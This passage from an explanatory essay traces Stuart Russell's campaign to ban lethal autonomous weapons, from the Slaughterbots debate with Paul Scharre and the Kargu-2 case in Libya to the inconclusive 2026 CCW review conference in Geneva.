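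The states agreed to continue the talks in 2018. Russell called this a small victory because any of them could have stopped the process, and he thought Russia was the most likely to do so. France and Germany had proposed a political declaration on human control, without much success. Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than 50 percent.

### Scharre's objections and Russell's reply

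Scharre, who had spoken alongside Russell in 2015, responded to the film in *IEEE Spectrum* on 22 December 2017. In the extract on his institute's website, CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he granted that the film worked as propaganda but wrote that it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there was no effective defence, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

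Russell replied to Scharre in the same magazine on 23 January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They thought history contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would be useless or harmful, and they called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

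Scharre was most scornful of how the film treated defences. The US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, burn out, hack and net small drones, and he wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast through walls to let the small ones in, and he answered that defenders could put up several layers. Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that he knew of no effective countermeasure. The US Navy had a laser, but it shot down fairly large drones, and only one at a time. Engineers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Defensive swarms would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attacker might strike.

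Chicken wire can protect a building, but it does little for people in the street. Scharre has the better case for military bases and for later attacks because, as he told Breaking Defense, people have more reason to invest in defences as a threat grows. Breaking Defense suggested that a mass drone attack might work only once, like hijacking airliners with box cutters. Even a single successful attack could be enough to support Russell's argument if it were large.

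Scharre and Russell disagreed less about mass production than they seemed to. Scharre doubted that governments would make these drones by the million to use as weapons of mass destruction. Russell agreed that the drones could not become such weapons without mass production, and he wanted a treaty to prevent it. But he also appealed to governments' self-interest, and if the weapons would make every country less safe, governments might decline to build them even without a treaty. His case for a treaty therefore depends on governments being tempted anyway, by fear that a rival will build the weapons first or by the profits from selling them. That is plausible, and many arms races work this way, but neither man could show what governments would do.

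Scharre thought nothing, including a ban, could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell had already conceded that a ban would not stop people from making a few, but he feared that legal factories would make swarms as easy to buy as assault rifles. Kallenborn pointed out in 2021 that even rich groups have failed with advanced weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo may have had around a billion dollars, but when a member fell into a vat of what it believed was botulinum toxin, he came out unharmed. Russell replied that no company had been selling biological weapons to such groups, whereas companies already sold autonomous weapons. Even if a group could buy the weapons, it would still need to store, transport and launch large numbers of them without being caught, so a small state seems a more likely buyer.

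Scharre also doubted that a treaty would cover the weapons in the film, because they were "fairly discriminate", meaning they hit the people their users chose. A treaty against indiscriminate weapons might not cover them, but a ban on weapons that select human targets would. To enforce a ban, Russell proposed inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention and a requirement that manufacturers check their customers' identities and report large orders. He considered the lack of such measures a major weakness of the biological weapons treaty.

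Scharre replied again in February 2018, commenting that people who agree about the technology can still disagree about "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react" (CNAS, 2018). He cited two recent attacks by non-state groups, one on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and one on an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

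He took the danger of governments using autonomous weapons against their own people more seriously. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he recalled that soldiers in Eastern Europe had sometimes refused to fire on their fellow citizens at the end of the Cold War. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove this check, one of the last on a dictator. This may be a stronger reason for a treaty than the scenes in the film, because a government can repress its people with far fewer than a million weapons and would not need to get them past any defences.

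### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

China's delegate had told the 2015 meeting that it was too early to say whether autonomous weapons would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The answer affects where governments should negotiate, since the CCW deals with conventional weapons. Many officials use "weapons of mass destruction" to mean chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Russell said he had met a lot of resistance to adding drone swarms to that list. He thinks it self-evident that a weapon qualifies if one person can use it to kill a million people by typing a command.

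Kallenborn (2020) examined the question at length in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argued that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they could exceed any threshold for mass casualties. He also thinks that swarms, like traditional weapons of mass destruction, would do harm that their users cannot control. Even a small error rate matters with 10,000 drones, and one drone could pass its mistake on to all the others.

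Russell and Kallenborn therefore both class swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but for nearly opposite reasons. Russell fears a swarm that kills exactly the people its owner has chosen, while Kallenborn fears one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Both are possible, since a swarm could be used for genocide even if it made many errors in singling out an ethnic group. But selectivity makes swarms less comparable to nerve gas or nuclear bombs. Kallenborn saw another difference. In a summary for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, he said that swarms could cause mass casualties but would probably be poor strategic deterrents.

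The label has practical consequences. Kallenborn wanted to extend UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to pass laws keeping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from non-state groups, to cover swarms. He also noted that American terrorism law already defines the term broadly enough to include some explosives. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* describes how critics of the Iraq War thought the term had made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Russell's use of the term carries a similar risk, because it fits the million-weapon attack he imagines but not a drone that kills one person, although the same treaty would ban both.

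### The size limit discussed in Boston

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, including AI researchers and experts from the military, arms control and diplomacy. Russell recalls that the discussion seemed to be making no progress until the group began to consider compromises, such as a ban on autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. He had already suggested to Crowder in 2017 that a partial ban might cover anti-personnel weapons and leave out submarines and aerial combat.

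The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. As Russell tells it in Issues in Science and Technology, an engineer in Russia had devised a musket ball that exploded inside a person. Russian diplomats feared an arms race and called a meeting, where states banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams but kept large artillery shells legal.

In the 2021 podcast Russell mentioned a minimum payload of five or 20 kilograms. At five kilograms, a container that can carry 26 tonnes would hold at most about 5,000 weapons instead of a million, and fewer once the weight of the aircraft is included. Each weapon could kill several people, but an attacker would need far more transport to kill a city's population. Either minimum would rule out the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive, but not Israel's Harpy 2, which carries about 23.

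Russell thought the major powers would be attracted to a ban on swarms for mass killing that let them go on developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, because none would then fear that a rival was secretly getting ahead. Kallenborn thought they also had a military reason to agree. In a modelling study at the US Naval Postgraduate School, about four out of eight attacking drones typically got past the defences of an American destroyer. Some of those drones were cheap commercial models, so powers with expensive ships and aircraft have a lot to lose if such weapons spread.

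Russell considered the compromise better than nothing but far from ideal. Under it, governments would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller and cheaper weapons, and a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical ban even forbids armies from using irritants that many countries let their police use. Inspectors would still have to examine software, unless the limit applied to small piloted drones too.

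## The Reith Lecture and what followed, 2021 to 2026

CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a notice from a research centre at Berkeley, lists two articles from that summer. One, in *IEEE Spectrum*, was titled "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned". In the other, in the *Financial Times*, Russell urged a ban "before they become a threat". Both titles are defensible, though they seem to conflict, because companies were advertising weapons with autonomous modes but nobody had shown the swarms that Russell feared most.

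Later that year he gave the Reith Lectures, a series of radio talks that the BBC has broadcast almost every year since 1948. His four lectures were called *Living With Artificial Intelligence*. The BBC recorded the second, "The Future Role of AI in Warfare", in Manchester on 3 November 2021 and broadcast it on 8 December.

### The case on the radio

Russell called for a worldwide ban on the "dehumanisation of life-and-death decision-making" (quoted in Mather's *Weekly Worker* article, *Rise of the killer machines*). This is a moral argument, whereas in Geneva he had relied more on self-interest. It may have suited a radio audience better than a room of diplomats.

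He also told listeners that he was not attacking defence research in general. He repeated this in June 2023 to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). If people's taxes pay someone to die in their defence, he said, it is "hardly a moral position" to refuse to help protect that person.

Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), an article on the whole lecture series, discussed Russell's earlier argument that autonomous weapons need only existing technology. In the lecture, he could also cite a case from a real war.

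### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Scott's 2022 conference paper on the lecture, *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, reports that Russell said a Kargu-2 drone had already been used in Libya. A Turkish manufacturer with government links unveiled the Kargu in 2017. Russell's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* describes the Kargu-2 as the size of a dinner plate and capable of 90 miles per hour.

The claim about Libya comes from a UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on the country. In its 2021 report, the panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" in 2020 by combat drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators.

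The panel did not establish which weapon hit whom, or that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself. A weapon that can attack without a link to an operator may still have a person guiding it in a given attack. Russell's essay says the fighters were "autonomously" hunted down, but he added "autonomously" to the panel's words.

He argues that the attacks broke the rule of military necessity because their targets were combatants in full retreat. This is doubtful, since an army may generally attack retreating soldiers who have not surrendered under the law of war. His other point, that the drones were in Libya despite a UN arms embargo, is stronger.

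Turkey denied that the Kargu was autonomous. Russell told the Lords inquiry that when he spoke about the drone at a CCW meeting in Geneva in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador read a prepared statement. The ambassador called the claim a slander and said nobody had ever advertised the Kargu as autonomous. Russell had saved a copy of the original advertisements, which he said promised autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition.

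The advertisements undermine the ambassador's denial, but they cannot show what happened in Libya. Arms companies have reasons to exaggerate. In 2022 the maker of the KUB-BLA, a small Russian drone that crashes into its target, claimed that the drone could identify targets with AI, but CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* doubted that Russia had used such weapons in Ukraine. The Kargu-2 is therefore good evidence that a company was offering an autonomous weapon, but much weaker evidence that such a weapon had killed anyone.

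### Scott's objections

Ten people spoke from the audience in Manchester, and three of them worked in defence. Air Commodore David Rowland was from the Ministry of Defence, Steven Meers headed the AI laboratory at the government's defence research agency, and Keith Dear directed AI innovation at Fujitsu's defence business. By Scott's count, the three spoke for 4 minutes and 43 seconds in total, and Russell spoke for nearly 43 minutes, or 74% of the programme.

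Scott, who teaches at De Montfort University, thinks this format looked like an open debate but wasn't one. He objects that Russell had campaigned for a ban, had helped to make *Slaughterbots* and had never worked with the military, yet would become the expert voice on the subject. This is a complaint about the BBC more than about Russell's argument, and Scott accepts that a biased speaker can be right. His objection to the title is stronger, because it referred to the role of AI in warfare, while the lecture dealt almost entirely with one kind of weapon.

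Scott expected AI to matter more in other parts of an army. He cited figures showing that combat troops made up only 11% of the US Army's strength in 2005, during the Iraq war. Software that predicts when vehicles will break down, or drives supply trucks, could therefore affect far more of the army's work than an autonomous weapon would. He also criticised Russell for ignoring software that helps commanders decide. Such software might list the options and estimate the likely results, advantages and disadvantages of each, while leaving the choice to a person. Scott thought that better planning might shorten wars and save lives.

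Russell answers some of this in Issues in Science and Technology, where he writes that he does not want to ban all military uses of AI and that some, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial. An argument for banning autonomous weapons does not have to cover other military uses of AI, such as in supply trucks.

Scott also thought Russell wanted to end all research on autonomous weapons, which would rule out research on how to stop them. Russell told the Lords inquiry that trying to contain the software was "probably futile" and that a ban would apply to the physical weapons. Work on defences could continue under such a ban.

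Scott called the threat "currently non-existent", although he accepted that a Kargu-2 had been used in Libya. His hardest objection is that adversaries "will surely not be as punctilious" as Western armies. Russell replies by pointing to what he calls the sole ownership fallacy, the assumption that only one's own side will have the weapons. The weapons protect soldiers only if the enemy has none. He told the peers that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, Britain's opposition to a treaty was a policy of "military suicide", because it left Britain's enemies free to build them.

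That is a strong reason to want a treaty that everyone obeys, but it does not show what to do about a government that refuses to sign, or signs and cheats. Russell relied on the difficulty of hiding mass production to deter cheating, and he suggested a hardware rule for piloted weapons. Manufacturers would have to keep the onboard computer physically separate from the circuit that fires the weapon or drops the grenade. Otherwise a government could make its whole stock of piloted drones autonomous with a software update after inspectors left.

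The rule would suit a drone that drops grenades but would be harder to apply to one that crashes into its target, because the computer that steers the drone also delivers the explosive. A government could also rewire its drones, but rewiring a million of them would take much longer than updating their software, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing.

### Russell's verdict on his own campaign

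Russell published his essay in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2022, after another round of CCW talks had failed. By then he had given dozens of presentations, several at the UN, taken part in hundreds of media interviews and events, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. He concluded that policy advocacy, public outreach and private meetings of experts had "all yielded little progress so far". Thirty countries supported a ban, as did 61% of adults in a poll across 28 countries, but the United States and Russia had blocked any discussion of a binding text.

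Russell thought both sides had spent too long on whether the weapons would hit the right people. He believed this distracted from how the weapons would change the balance of power and threaten everyone's personal security, and he called the early emphasis on accidental killing a strategic mistake.

A year later, Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that AI researchers were surprised by how slowly autonomous weapons were arriving. He said part of the reason was caution about the law. Christof Heyns had warned in 2013 that the weapons might not be able to tell civilians from combatants, so a commander who launched one anyway could not easily call the result an honest mistake. If Russell is right, the argument about accidents helped to delay the weapons even though it had not produced a treaty.

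In 2022 Russell expected the diplomacy to move "inevitably" to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a decision. He cited the precedent of the nuclear test-ban treaty, which stalled in the Conference on Disarmament before the Assembly adopted it in 1996. But when he wrote, the treaty had still not entered into force because the United States and several other countries had not ratified it, so the precedent is less encouraging than he suggests.

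He also returned to his 2015 plan of getting professional societies to take a position. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with 400,000 members, was working on one, and he was starting a task force at the Association for Computing Machinery.

Early in 2023 Russell published a second commentary in *Nature*, whose title argued that the war in Ukraine "shows why the world must enact a ban". Around the same time CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported on a poll he and his colleagues had conducted, which found a consensus in the field that a graduate student could produce the technology for AI-powered drones. That June he told the Lords inquiry that small autonomous weapons might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6.

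In one of his latest published remarks on the subject, Russell told Scientific American in 2024 that under some definitions, which require abilities far beyond today's AI, a weapon would have to "wake up in the morning" and choose on its own to attack Russia. By November 2026 he was warning about freely available AI models. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports an interview in which he said that people could strip the safeguards from these models and use them to make biological weapons. He suggested building a lock into computer chips, since nobody can recall software once it has spread. His earlier proposal to control drone hardware rested on much the same reasoning.

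### What the wars have shown

Russell's 2015 forecast in Geneva that a basic autonomous weapon would take at most 18 months to develop looks roughly right if the Kargu's advertisements were accurate. His forecast of mass killing has not come true, and most of the drones that changed the war in Ukraine had human pilots. Russell told the peers in 2023 that these drones dropped grenades into trenches and found targets for artillery, which probably raised casualties among soldiers. This supports his earlier reply to those who hoped that robots would make war less bloody, but it also shows how much harm small drones can do without autonomy.

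By 2026 software was doing more of the work. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, says that armies had used semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A person typically still chooses the target for these weapons, and software handles some of the other tasks, such as steering, so they fall outside Russell's definition. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists say that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few cases, but not widely.

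Max Tegmark said much more starkly in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". If "Slaughterbots" means the swarms in the film, the news reports do not support him. They describe a few uses of individual weapons, but no attack in which thousands of small drones hunted people on their own.

The lack of such an attack does not refute Russell, who always said that the timing depended on whether a government paid for mass production. But he had also called the weapons tempting, and by 2026 no government was known to have built them on that scale. He attributes this to legal caution and to human pilots still doing better than AI when the weapons are used in small numbers. Neither reason is permanent, because jamming gives both sides in a war a reason to do without the pilot's radio link,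 and AI keeps improving.

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person orders the strike, even when that person has very little time to think. AFP's *'Killer robots' talks in battle against the clock* (2026) describes armies turning to AI to identify and strike targets faster. The spread of software that advises on targets supports Scott's prediction about where armies would use AI more than it supports Russell's warning. Campaigners do not always distinguish such software from autonomous weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, spoke in November 2026 of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle".

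### From New York back to Geneva

The General Assembly took up the subject, as Russell had expected. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. Few governments opposed either resolution, but neither resolution opened negotiations on a treaty.

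The drafting stayed in Geneva. In 2023 CCW members told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries said the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 said so. They hoped to start negotiating at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026.

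The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's midweek count, out of 128 members. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. Britain, France and Germany proposed leaving open whether an agreement would be binding. Russell had first appealed to the self-interest of the major military powers eleven years earlier, and had still not persuaded the most important of them.

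Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) covers the negotiations over the text through the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies confirm the main points.

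By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", a term few people there seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and a later meeting will have to decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

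In a statement, the Swiss government called this a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one because it calls for an instrument, not just elements of one. But Russia and the United States can still block the result, and they no longer have to object to a treaty in principle, since nobody has agreed to write one. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

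Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it postponed the problem for two more years. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Tegmark called the agreement "empty" and urged governments to take the issue to another assembly.

That would follow Russell's 2022 recommendation. The countries that want a treaty could write one without Russia's consent, either through the General Assembly or in a separate process like the one that banned landmines. But they could not make the opponents join, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the landmine treaty.
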